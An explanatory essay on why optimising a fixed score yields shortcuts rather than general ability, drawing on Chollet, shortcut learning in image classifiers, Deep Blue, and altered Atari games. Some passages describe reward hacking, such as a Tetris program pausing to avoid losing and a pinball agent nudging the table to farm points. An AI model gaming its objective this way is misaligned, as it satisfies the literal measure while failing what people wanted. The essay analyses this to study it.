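# Why optimising for a narrow performance measure produces shortcuts rather than general ability: cases from games and robotics

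## The argument: fixed objectives, shortcuts and general ability

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually judge their systems by a performance measure, a number such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly, the points it collects in a video game, or its record against human champions. People read this number as a sign of how capable a system is. They also use it to build the system, since training algorithms and research teams keep the changes that raise the score. But changes that raise the score don't always make the system more capable. A system may reach a high score by a shortcut, a way of doing well on the measure without the ability people took it to indicate.

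In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, turned the familiar worry about narrow performance measures into a general argument. He argued that decades of record scores at chess, Go and video games had brought the field little closer to machines with general ability because of how it set its goals.

### Training, skill and generalisation

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The parameters start out random. In gradient descent, the standard training method, the network receives an example, such as a photograph, and produces an answer. A formula called the loss function measures the error in that answer as a number, and the algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that number. After millions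 of adjustments the answers are mostly right, but nothing in the procedure checks how the network arrives at them.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks without a list of correct answers, such as playing a game or walking. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after its actions. A rule called the policy, usually a neural network, chooses each action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The designer writes the reward, and anything the designer wanted but left out of it has no effect on training.

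Chollet uses "skill" to mean performance on one task known in advance. General ability is the capacity to handle, or quickly learn, tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. If an engineer foresaw a situation and wrote in the answer, a program can succeed in it without general ability, even though the situation is new to the program.

Chollet marked out several degrees between no generalisation and full generality. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task when developers have anticipated how the examples might vary, which makes the variations "known unknowns". For example, a network trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs it has never processed. Broad generalisation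 means also handling "unknown unknowns", situations that nobody thought of when writing the objective, across a whole domain such as driving or housework. A domestic robot that could enter a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee would qualify. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example of it outside biology.

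### The steps of the argument

Chollet began by conceding that a measure of performance on one task is adequate if it captures exactly what people want from the system. Someone who wants only a chess-playing machine should measure how well it plays chess. Often, though, the measure stands in for something else. Thomas and Uminsky (2022), in *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*, give the example of a video's watch time, a proxy for viewers' satisfaction, which nobody can measure directly.

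Chollet continued that once people have settled on an objective, the search for a solution is prone to take every shortcut that satisfies it, whether the search is by gradient descent or by human researchers. The loss function doesn't distinguish between two solutions with the same score, so gradient descent ends with whichever is easier to reach, even if the designers had the other in mind. Researchers face social pressure to take shortcuts. In *Shortcuts* (2020), an essay in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis wrote that benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which laboratories compare their systems, give researchers a strong incentive to devise algorithms that beat the existing results, and much less incentive to understand either the algorithms or the benchmarks. Unlike gradient descent, however, researchers can notice that a benchmark has stopped being informative and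 replace it.

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a "shortcut rule" that people who concentrate on one measure of success will reach their goal but do worse on everything the measure did not cover. His example is a film-recommendation contest in which Netflix offered $1 million for the highest score. The winners optimised for accurate predictions, but Netflix never used their system because it was too complicated and needed too much computing power. Economists know a related effect as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular wording, which *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits to Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

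Chollet argued that one has to optimise for flexibility itself when nobody can write a complete objective beforehand, or when the aim is a general-purpose machine that needs little further engineering. He put most real-world robotics in the first category. A robot in a street or a home will encounter events that its designers did not foresee and so could not score.

Chollet argues that a machine can solve even a very hard task without acquiring general ability. A person with general ability can apply it to chess and much else, but a solution to chess need not contain any, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue proved, in his view, in 1997. When the task is fixed, engineers can describe in arbitrary detail what the machine must do, which removes the novelty that general ability is needed to handle. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that solving one task by unintelligent means is always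 easier than solving the general problem, so people will do that "100% of the time".

This is a stronger claim than the 2019 wording, "prone to", and no set of examples could establish it. It also depends on shortcuts being easier to produce than general ability, which may not be true everywhere. The evolution of brains, which the textbook itself discusses, is a difficult case for the claim. Natural selection works through something like a single measure, reproductive success, yet it produced general ability. Chollet's explanation is that animals' surroundings became too changeable for DNA to encode the right behaviour in advance, so selection came to favour adaptability. If that is right, a single measure can produce general ability, provided it applies across situations so varied that no easier solution works. Shortcuts would then result from a narrow range of situations at least as much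 as from a narrow score.

### How to buy skill: the lookup table

Chollet's simplest illustration is a program with a table that pairs situations in a video game with good actions to take in them. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar one in the table, according to a fixed rule for comparing situations, and repeats the action paired with it. This is called nearest-neighbour search. With a few hundred entries the program will play badly, because even the nearest entry is usually not very similar. As entries are added, the matches get closer. With unlimited training data, the program plays well because almost any situation in the game has a close match in the table with the right action attached.

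The extra data did not improve the program's ability to generalise, because that ability depends on the rule for comparing situations, which stays the same however many entries the table holds. If the game changes slightly, in a way that a human player would adjust to at once, many of the stored actions become wrong and somebody has to fill the table again.

The example shows that great skill does not imply general ability. It does not show that any particular skilled system works like the table, because it assumes unlimited resources. A rich game has far more possible situations than any computer could store, so a network that plays it well after a finite amount of practice must have learned some regularities that a bare list lacks. Chollet went further in 2019 and judged the deep learning models of the day, which are networks with many layers, to be conceptually similar to such a table.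 His evidence included a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive a car from examples alone. That was an empirical judgement about one generation of systems, and it may not hold for later ones.

Experimenters can "buy" skill, as Chollet put it, with more data or with built-in knowledge. Suppose an engineer works out how to answer one type of IQ test question and writes the method as a program. The program passes, but only the engineer used any intelligence. Chollet thought such a program was no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Most systems combine built-in knowledge with data, and adding more of either can raise the score without improving generalisation.

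Skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game. A strong human player must have learned it within one lifetime, using an ability that would have served for many other things. The inference fails for a machine that came by its skill differently. Chollet also used this point to answer a long-standing complaint, recorded by the writer Pamela McCorduck, that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence, so that whenever a computer manages something new, somebody says it was not really thinking. He thought the complaint confused a process with its product, since researchers used intelligence to make the chess program but it does not follow that the program is intelligent.

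He also tried to turn the argument into a formula. In outline, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

so that bought skill enlarges the bottom of the fraction along with the top. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of program lengths. One takes the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and asks what share of it somebody would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples. (A fuller version also takes into account what the developers built into the system.) Where the training solution works unchanged on the test, the difficulty is zero and success earns no credit.

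The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich found this unconvincing. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) showed that the difficulty score can depend heavily on the language in which the programs are written. Suppose the remaining part is 1 unit long and the whole solution is 100, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that adds a million units to both lengths, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, so the same task now has a difficulty of nearly 1. Gurevich allowed that people could agree on a single language, but no procedure can compute these shortest lengths or even approximate them within a fixed error. He also discussed the measure with Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, who asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. These objections do not affect the reasoning about shortcuts, which does not use the formula, and Gurevich himself thought it hard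 to deny that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence. But they leave general ability without an agreed unit, so the evidence has to come from the simpler test of changing the task and observing what the system does.

### Shortcut learning in neural networks

Chollet argued largely from history and thought experiments. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at how a trained network learns a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify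 the pictures by position rather than shape.

At least three rules would have classified the training pictures correctly: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favoured shape. Most benchmarks use test data from the same source as the training data, and such a test would not have distinguished the rules either. Only a test on systematically different data can do that. Which shortcut is easiest depends on the system being trained as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a design that applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way.

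The same thing happens outside toy problems. One network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals with good accuracy but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Other networks recognised cows well but failed when the cow stood on a beach, because cows appeared with grass in the training photographs. Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that appeared to tell apart subtle colours on the walls of a maze, until the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint.

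Geirhos and colleagues observe that enlarging a dataset, even by orders of magnitude, does not by itself remove shortcuts, because the larger dataset still shows cows on grass. Deliberate variety does help. For example, robots trained in simulation cope better with the real world if the simulation varies colours, textures and lighting. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend tests that most current models struggle with. Such tests are useful for finding faults, but the failures they produce are weak evidence of how often systems fail overall. They conclude that nobody should credit a network with a higher ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result, not that networks are incapable of such abilities.

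### Three different things called shortcuts

The pneumonia network was properly scored on whether its diagnoses were correct, but it relied on an accidental cue because hospital and disease were correlated in its training data. The problem appeared only at other hospitals. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can fail similarly when it competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the rewarded one during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

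A badly written reward causes a different problem, which appears even under the training conditions. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to play Tetris but avoided losing by pausing the game. It met the literal objective, but the objective was wrong. This problem is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking. The remedy is a better reward, though Geirhos and colleagues stress how hard it is to write one without loopholes.

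Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by the rules, as its makers had intended, so it did neither of these things. A solution engineered for one task counts as a shortcut only if people had also hoped that a machine would need general reasoning ability to play chess. In that case the researchers took the shortcut, and the program itself doesn't need fixing.

Chollet's rule covers all of these, which makes it easy to count evidence for one as evidence for another. A network that mistakes grass for a cow reveals a gap in its training data, and a program that pauses Tetris to avoid losing reveals a careless objective. Neither is much evidence about whether mastering a well-specified task without shortcuts leads to more general ability, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

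### What would count against the argument

Another record score would not be a counterexample to the argument, because we should expect record scores if the argument is right. In 2019 Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might turn out to generalise more strongly. As evidence, he wanted to know how much built-in knowledge and data a system needs to acquire a skill, and how far the test departs from anything its developers anticipated. A system trained on one narrow measure would be a counterexample if, without new engineering or a large amount of new data, it coped with altered rules or learned a substantially different task about as fast as a person does.

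Good results on a wide range of tests can be weak evidence of general ability. *Putting Psychology to the Test* recommends judging models jointly on many tasks to mitigate Goodhart's law. Chollet objects that developers who know the tasks beforehand can train a system to do each one well, so a longer list measures more skills but still not general ability. He therefore designed the ARC-AGI tests around puzzles meant to be new to both the system and its developers.

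ImageNet is a good candidate for a counterexample to the half of the argument that concerns research communities, because it was a narrow contest that yielded something widely useful. This large collection of labelled photographs, begun in 2009, became the standard contest in image recognition. According to the Gradient essay, networks could score well on it by using backgrounds and textures. But the essay also credits ImageNet with opening the way to the deep learning revolution, after Krizhevsky and colleagues showed in 2012 that deep networks could handle its scale and variety. So the pursuit of one score produced systems that relied on shortcuts, but it also gave the field its most widely used method. Chollet could answer that each new application of the method needed its own training data, and that a widely applicable method is not a system with general ability. That seems fair, but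 it does not justify his remark that developing such systems teaches nothing about achieving generality. Whether it did depends on what came later, which he could not have known in 2019.

If a system fails when the scenery changes, and a modest amount of variety in training fixes the problem, then the training data were too narrow and the objective may have been fine. The failures that support Chollet's argument are those that return in a new form each time the developers fix the last one.

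## Chess: how researchers reached the goal without general intelligence

For decades, many computer scientists regarded chess as a test of whether a machine could think. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, but it could only play chess. Whether that was a shortcut depends on what researchers had hoped to gain from chess.

### What researchers expected of a chess program

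Chess was a convenient research problem because it has exact rules, a result that anyone can check, and human players of every standard to measure a program against. Early researchers also hoped that chess would teach them how to solve a larger class of problems, and many of them enjoyed the game.

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote an early chess program, known by their initials as NSS. In a 1958 paper they suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* entry, but it took forty years.

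Chollet tells this history through a later paper by Newell, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972, published in 1973), which comments on work that psychologists had presented at a symposium. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the paper gave new impetus to the quest for a machine that could outplay any human, and in *Deep Learning with Python* he says that Newell proposed chess as a new grand goal for AI. Neither description fits the paper well. Newell admired the psychologists' experiments but doubted that they would ever add up to a theory of the mind. Psychologists kept testing small either-or questions, such as whether people have one memory structure or two. But the same person may do the same task by radically different methods, depending on their goal, their knowledge and minor details of the task, so a critic could always explain a result away by proposing another method.

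One remedy he suggested was to explain a single complex task in full. His examples included Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people do calculations such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model depended on half a dozen or more quantities, including the time a person needs to transfer something to or from memory. He measured them in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them until the model fitted, so the results of the experiments had to be consistent with one another.

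Newell thought that chess could serve as a larger task of this kind. He listed the processes that people were known or believed to use when playing it: reasoning and search, means-ends analysis (choosing actions that reduce the distance to a goal), perception, memory, planning, evaluation, redefining the situation, and several varieties of learning, including study from books. Newell's reply to anyone who asked why it should be chess was "Why not? Or pick another." He added that no task is universal and that the important thing was to settle on one.

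He was asking psychologists to explain how people learn and play chess, and a machine that won by other means would not have helped them do that. His worry was about psychology. He called AI a distinct enterprise and thought it was already accumulating results. Chess was also already a goal for AI by 1973, more than a decade after NSS.

In his paper, Newell also proposed a single program that would take the instructions for many different experimental tasks and carry them all out. As an alternative, he mentioned a program that could sit a standard intelligence test. This proposal is closer to what Chollet wants from AI than a chess machine is, and it is the one Newell mostly pursued. It led to SOAR, a general problem-solving system he worked on until his death in 1992, according to *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a Mind Hacks blog post about the paper. Laird and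 Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, describe his whole career as the pursuit of one issue, the nature of the human mind.

The 1958 remark still supports Chollet's broader point that leading researchers expected chess to require something like general thought. But the 1973 proposal complicates his argument, because Newell also wanted to fix a single task in advance. He would have judged a program by how closely it matched the way people think. A detailed model of how a person does a task predicts how long they will take and how much they must hold in memory, and experimenters can check both predictions. A machine that examined millions of positions for each move would fail this test however many games it won. In this case, judging programs only by whether they won did more to encourage the shortcut than choosing chess did.

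### How Deep Blue won

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead through a branching tree of its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. The full tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a formula called the evaluation function. A simple one adds up the program's pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. The program then works backwards through the tree using a procedure called minimax, which chooses the highest score on the program's turns and assumes the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs.

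Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as a full search but examines fewer positions. Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3, 5 and 8 to the program. The opponent would choose the first, so A is worth 3. If the first reply the program examines for B leads to a position worth 2, it can skip the other two, because the opponent can already hold B to 2 or less, which is worse than A.

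The deeper alpha-beta search looks, the larger the share of positions it can skip. With 35 legal moves in every position, a rough average for chess, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means scoring 35⁴ final positions, or about 1.5 million. If alpha-beta search examines the best move first every time, it needs to score only 2 × 35² − 1, or 2,449. No program can always put the best move first, since it would then have no need to search, but reasonable guesses achieve much of the reduction. The method let machines win at chess without thinking like humans, though the Chess Programming Wiki lists among its several independent inventors Newell and Simon, who had hoped that chess would reveal how humans think.

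Some early programs imitated human players by considering only a few plausible moves in each position, which meant they could discard the best move without examining it. David Slate and his co-author Atkin abandoned this kind of selection. The developers of Cray Blitz, which won the computer world championship in 1983, later did the same, because they had found that the time saved was often not worth the risk and a faster computer let them do without the selection. Belle, an earlier champion, had already provided good evidence that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge, but AI researchers were slow to accept the idea.

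Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, started from Belle. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals in designing Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Assuming 35 moves per position, a thousandfold speedup extends a full search by about two moves, or a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search by nearly four. Deep Blue's 480 custom chess chips provided most of its computing power.

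Its builders relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. They gave it an evaluation function far more detailed than a count of the pieces, and tuned much of it by hand. They also added a library of opening moves and a set of endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. These tables are a real example of the lookup table in Chollet's thought experiment, except that they have no gaps, so the program never needs to find a similar position.

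Most of the abilities on Newell's list turned out to be unnecessary. Deep Blue's team stored openings in the machine, so it did not have to study them as human players do. A program that searches deeply enough will also find many of the moves a person would find by planning an attack, because those moves lead to positions with high scores. Researchers did not need to build a machine that could redefine a situation or analyse its own past games.

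Deep Blue used a form of alpha-beta search. Chollet's textbook mistakenly states that an algorithm called A-star was central to it, although he correctly described the program in 2019 as based on minimax and tree search. A-star finds the shortest route to a known goal, such as a place on a map, by repeatedly extending the partial route with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. It makes no allowance for an opponent who chooses every second step. The mistake doesn't affect Chollet's argument, because neither algorithm is a model of human thought.

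These methods depend heavily on particular features of chess. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as saying that chess programs capture some human abilities but "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". In Go, an empty board offers 361 possible moves, so looking four moves ahead gives nearly 17 billion sequences, compared with 1.5 million in the chess example. A formula that scores a Go position is also much harder to write, because the stones are all alike and their worth depends on the pattern they form. Deep Blue's approach was therefore a poor fit even for some other board games.

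### When winning became the purpose

Researchers had compared the role of chess in AI to that of the fruit fly in genetics, as a simple case for working out general principles. McCarthy complained that competition had made computer chess develop as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, producing some science but mostly very fast flies.

Barbara Liskov took a different approach to chess research, studying how chess books teach people to win certain endgames. She showed that the books give something like a rule for telling whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than a complete procedure for choosing moves. The player has to work out how to reach the better position. McCarthy thought qualitative comparisons of this kind were an important part of human intelligence. Liskov's finding about how people reason was roughly what Newell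 had wanted from chess, but tournament results don't measure that kind of progress. If a program that discards moves the way a person does loses to one that examines every move, a team that wants to win has good reason to copy the second.

The Deep Blue team may not have taken a shortcut by its own standards. Hsu's article describes the task as solving the "computer chess problem", and winning at chess is a good measure for someone who wants a machine that plays chess, as Chollet concedes. The measure replaced the original goal over a longer period. Researchers in the 1950s wanted to beat strong players partly because they thought it would require an understanding of thought. Forty years later, engineers were still trying to beat strong players but no longer needed that reason. Chess is therefore weak evidence that researchers misunderstand what they are building, and better evidence that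 a research community can keep a measure after the original reason for it has gone.

By 1997 a machine had beaten the world chess champion, but none had general intelligence, which fits the textbook's rule that a narrow solution is easier to find than a general one. The narrow solution was still hard to find, as the failure of Simon's forecast shows. It took four decades and custom hardware, so people in the 1950s could reasonably have thought that a general solution might come first.

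The Netflix Prize followed part of the same pattern outside games, since the company never used the winning system. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, winning systems also go unused in most contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Netflix winners did produce the accurate predictions that the contest required, but the company lacked a cheaper and simpler system. Nobody had expected accurate film recommendations to bring general ability. The contest is good evidence that a single score leads people to neglect whatever it leaves out, but it has little bearing on whether narrow tasks lead to general intelligence.

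### The "AI effect"

Deep Blue is an obvious example for people who complain that the standards for machine intelligence keep shifting, which Pamela McCorduck called the "AI effect". In 1958, victory over the world chess champion would have seemed an excellent sign of machine intelligence. Chollet also quotes Reed's version of the complaint: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." According to Reed, people stop regarding a machine's achievement as intelligent when they know how the machine does it.

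Chollet argues that a machine need not acquire a skill the way a person does. He concludes from this that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

The critics did change their standard, but for a good reason rather than to avoid conceding defeat. If chess at the highest level required general planning and learning, a champion machine would have had those abilities, and its owners could have used them for other tasks. Deep Blue lacked them, so its win showed that the assumption behind the critics' standard was false.

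Reed's objection is stronger against people who dismiss a machine merely because they understand how it works. Engineers might one day understand every step by which a machine learns an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does, but that would be no reason to deny its ability. It is also unfair for critics to decide that a test was the wrong one only after a machine passes it. Chollet avoids doing this only if he says beforehand what would count, which is one reason to judge his argument by tests published in advance.

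### What carried over from game programs

Chollet concluded in 2019 that Deep Blue had taught researchers little, if anything, about human cognition. He wrote that neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it could generalise beyond similar board games. He extended the criticism to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed in 2016 and 2017. As far as he knew, neither had yet been applied outside board games.

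AlphaZero searched a tree of moves, as Deep Blue had, but used a neural network in place of an evaluation function written by engineers. The network learned to score positions and suggest promising moves by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The same training method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. Even within Go, human players later used unfamiliar tactics to beat very strong programs.

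DeepMind has since applied the method well beyond board games. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules, and it played both board games and Atari video games. AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as a single-player game, and AlphaDev did much the same for short sorting programs. AlphaProof combined related methods with a language model to search for formal mathematical proofs. Chollet's cautiously worded remark about applications is therefore out of date.

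For each of these systems, researchers had to describe the new problem in a suitable form and train the system on it, rather than reuse a trained chess program. They also chose problems that share some convenient features of board games. A computer can check a formal proof or a method of multiplication exactly, and can easily try millions of attempts. Running a household offers neither advantage. The later work is therefore consistent with Chollet's claim that a trained program's skill does not spread to other tasks. But it counts against his stronger claim that developing such programs teaches researchers nothing about achieving generality, because a method refined on games proved useful for problems outside games.

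Chollet's textbook gives some support to this objection. It says that search during a test has helped recent AI systems handle unfamiliar problems by letting them try many possible reasoning steps or candidate programs. This is only loosely related to looking ahead in chess, and Chollet is wary of solutions that succeed through enormous computing power. He writes that someone who has to go through every possible move to find the best one is not very intelligent. Still, if search helps a system handle unfamiliar problems, decades of research on efficient search were not wasted, even if Deep Blue was a dead end as a model of the mind.

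Unlike programs built only to play chess, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and can attempt many tasks. On Chollet's account, a system with general ability should be able to learn chess. It is hard to tell whether a language model that plays well has that ability, because its training text includes recorded games and chess commentary, so it may be recalling similar positions rather than reasoning about the current one. *Deep Learning with Python* gives a simple example of such recall. For some months after ChatGPT's release, the chatbot answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the familiar version of the question has equal weights. A similar test in chess would be to change how one piece moves, explain the new rule, and compare how quickly the model and a human player adjust.

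## Atari and CoinRun: what happens when a familiar game is changed

Video games are easy to alter, so a researcher can move an object, recolour it or stop it moving, then run a trained agent on the altered game to see what the agent learned from the original. Much of the evidence comes from old Atari games, which were not made for research, and from CoinRun, which researchers designed to measure generalisation.

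### The Atari benchmark

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. An emulator, software that imitates the console, sends the screen image to the program and accepts joystick moves in return. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced it as a platform for evaluating general agents that do not depend on knowledge of one domain. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the games suited this purpose because they are varied, challenging for people, and made by developers who had no stake in the experiments.

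An agent's result is the number of points it collects. The Atari benchmark became famous in 2015, when DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) reached human-level scores in a large fraction of the games. DQN is a neural network that takes recent screen images and estimates the total reward that will follow each possible joystick move, giving later rewards less weight. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate.

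Researchers normally trained and tested an agent on the same game. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a new network for each, so the network that had learned Pong could not play Breakout. The benchmark therefore measured the generality of the training method rather than of any agent it produced.

The Atari collection was an imperfect test even of methods. Its creators had proposed adjusting a method's settings on a few training games and then running the method unchanged on the others. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers sometimes chose the settings using the whole collection, or even separately for each game. Chollet's objection to tests whose tasks are known beforehand therefore applies to Atari too.

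### A program that replayed its best game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the emulator started every game from the same state. The same sequence of joystick moves therefore always produced the same result. A program could score well by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without using the picture on the screen.

Some of Machado's co-authors had written a program that did this, called the Brute. It stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree, along with the points each one earned. A single trial shows what a sequence is worth, because the outcome never varies. The Brute follows the best sequence it has found so far, but occasionally makes a random move in case that leads to a better one. In an early comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. It is even cruder than Chollet's lookup table, since it makes no use of similar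 situations.

Machado and colleagues responded by giving the emulator a 25% chance, at each step, of repeating the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent keeps choosing the new move, it takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one step late about 19% of the time and two steps late about 5% of the time. These "sticky actions" only slightly hinder a player who reacts to the screen. But once the emulator has repeated a move at the wrong moment, the rest of a memorised sequence no longer matches what is happening in the game.

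The table gives average scores after 50 million frames, or screen images, of practice.

| Game | Brute, original emulator | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original emulator | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

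On the original emulator, the Brute outscored DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders, so a high score did not prove that an agent was responding to the game. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its points in every game. DQN's scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that DQN had not been replaying a fixed sequence of actions.

Starting each game from a randomly chosen position would have been a weaker remedy, because the game is still completely predictable after the start. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute continue to do well under those conditions. Other researchers soon adopted sticky actions, and the software framework described in *Dopamine* (2018) uses them by default. In its developers' tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but an improved agent called Rainbow still outscored DQN.

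Sticky actions guard against only one shortcut, because they disturb the timing of moves but change nothing else about the game. An agent can cope with them and still rely on some feature of the screen that a human player would consider irrelevant.

### Breakout with a raised paddle

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an agent called A3C on the standard game and then tested it on altered versions without further practice. In one version, the paddle was a few pixels higher. In another, the player had to aim around a wall in the middle of the screen. In a third, the bricks formed a single target that reappeared somewhere else whenever the ball hit it.

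The researchers compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick. It then plans by working backwards from a reward to the moves that would produce it. The rules of motion were the same in every version, so in principle the Schema Network had nothing new to learn. It averaged 41 points with the raised paddle, 35 with the wall and 21 with the moving target. A3C averaged 11, 8 and 7, even with extra information about where the objects were.

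Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball. Their experiment only weakly supports this. They did not report A3C's score on standard Breakout, so readers can't tell how much skill it lost. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, when 200 million was usual on the Atari benchmark, so it may never have learned the original game well. The Schema Network was given a list of objects and their positions and did not have to interpret the screen. The result is evidence that a program can transfer what it learned from one version of Breakout to another, but it is weaker evidence that a well-trained deep network can't.

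### Pinball without flippers

Researchers can also examine an agent without changing the game. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, traced a network's output back through its layers and divided it among the pixels of the image, so that the shares add up to the output. Colouring the pixels by their share produces a heatmap showing which parts of the screen most influenced the decision.

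Heatmaps for a Breakout agent changed during training. The ball and paddle became prominent first, and the corners of the playing field became prominent later. By then the agent had learned to tunnel through the bricks at the side, an efficient strategy that human players also use.

After long training, the heatmaps for an agent that played Atari's pinball game were concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and did not highlight the flippers, which a player normally uses to keep the ball in play. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and found that the agent never needed the flippers. It nudged the table to move the ball over a switch four times, which activated a score multiplier, and then kept nudging so that the ball crossed a switch back and forth indefinitely.

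A real pinball machine would probably have registered a tilt and ended the turn. The Atari version allowed the nudges, so the agent was exploiting a gap in the game's rules, much as other agents exploit a badly written reward. Both agents had scored well after the same kind of training, and nobody could tell from the scores that only the Breakout agent's strategy resembled good play. The pinball agent would lose its advantage if the game were changed to penalise nudging.

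### Easier games that agents failed

Heatmaps can also mislead. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe agents that play Pong, a simple table-tennis game. The heatmaps highlight the ball and both paddles, but the agents had learned to use the computer opponent's paddle instead of the ball. That paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position indicates the ball's height. The researchers discovered the shortcut only by altering the game. When they hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse.

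Blüml and colleagues have since built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 alterations to Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so they overwrote values in the emulated console's memory during play. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

Most of the alterations make a game easier for a person, or no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one alteration stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. Using such alterations addresses the objection that agents in earlier tests might have done worse only because the altered game was harder.

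Several types of agent practised for 200 million frames with sticky actions switched on. Across about 30 alterations of 17 games, every type scored significantly lower on average than on the originals. About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned directly from screen images, lost more than half its score on 10 of the same 15 alterations.

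Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations used in the comparison with people partly because most agents did badly on them, so the count does not measure how often an arbitrary change would defeat an agent. An agent whose score falls sharply may also still play well. IMPALA's average over the wider set of alterations was still above that of expert human players. People also bring more to these games than 15 minutes of practice, since somebody playing Freeway for the first time already knows what a road is. Chollet's formula would count that earlier experience too.

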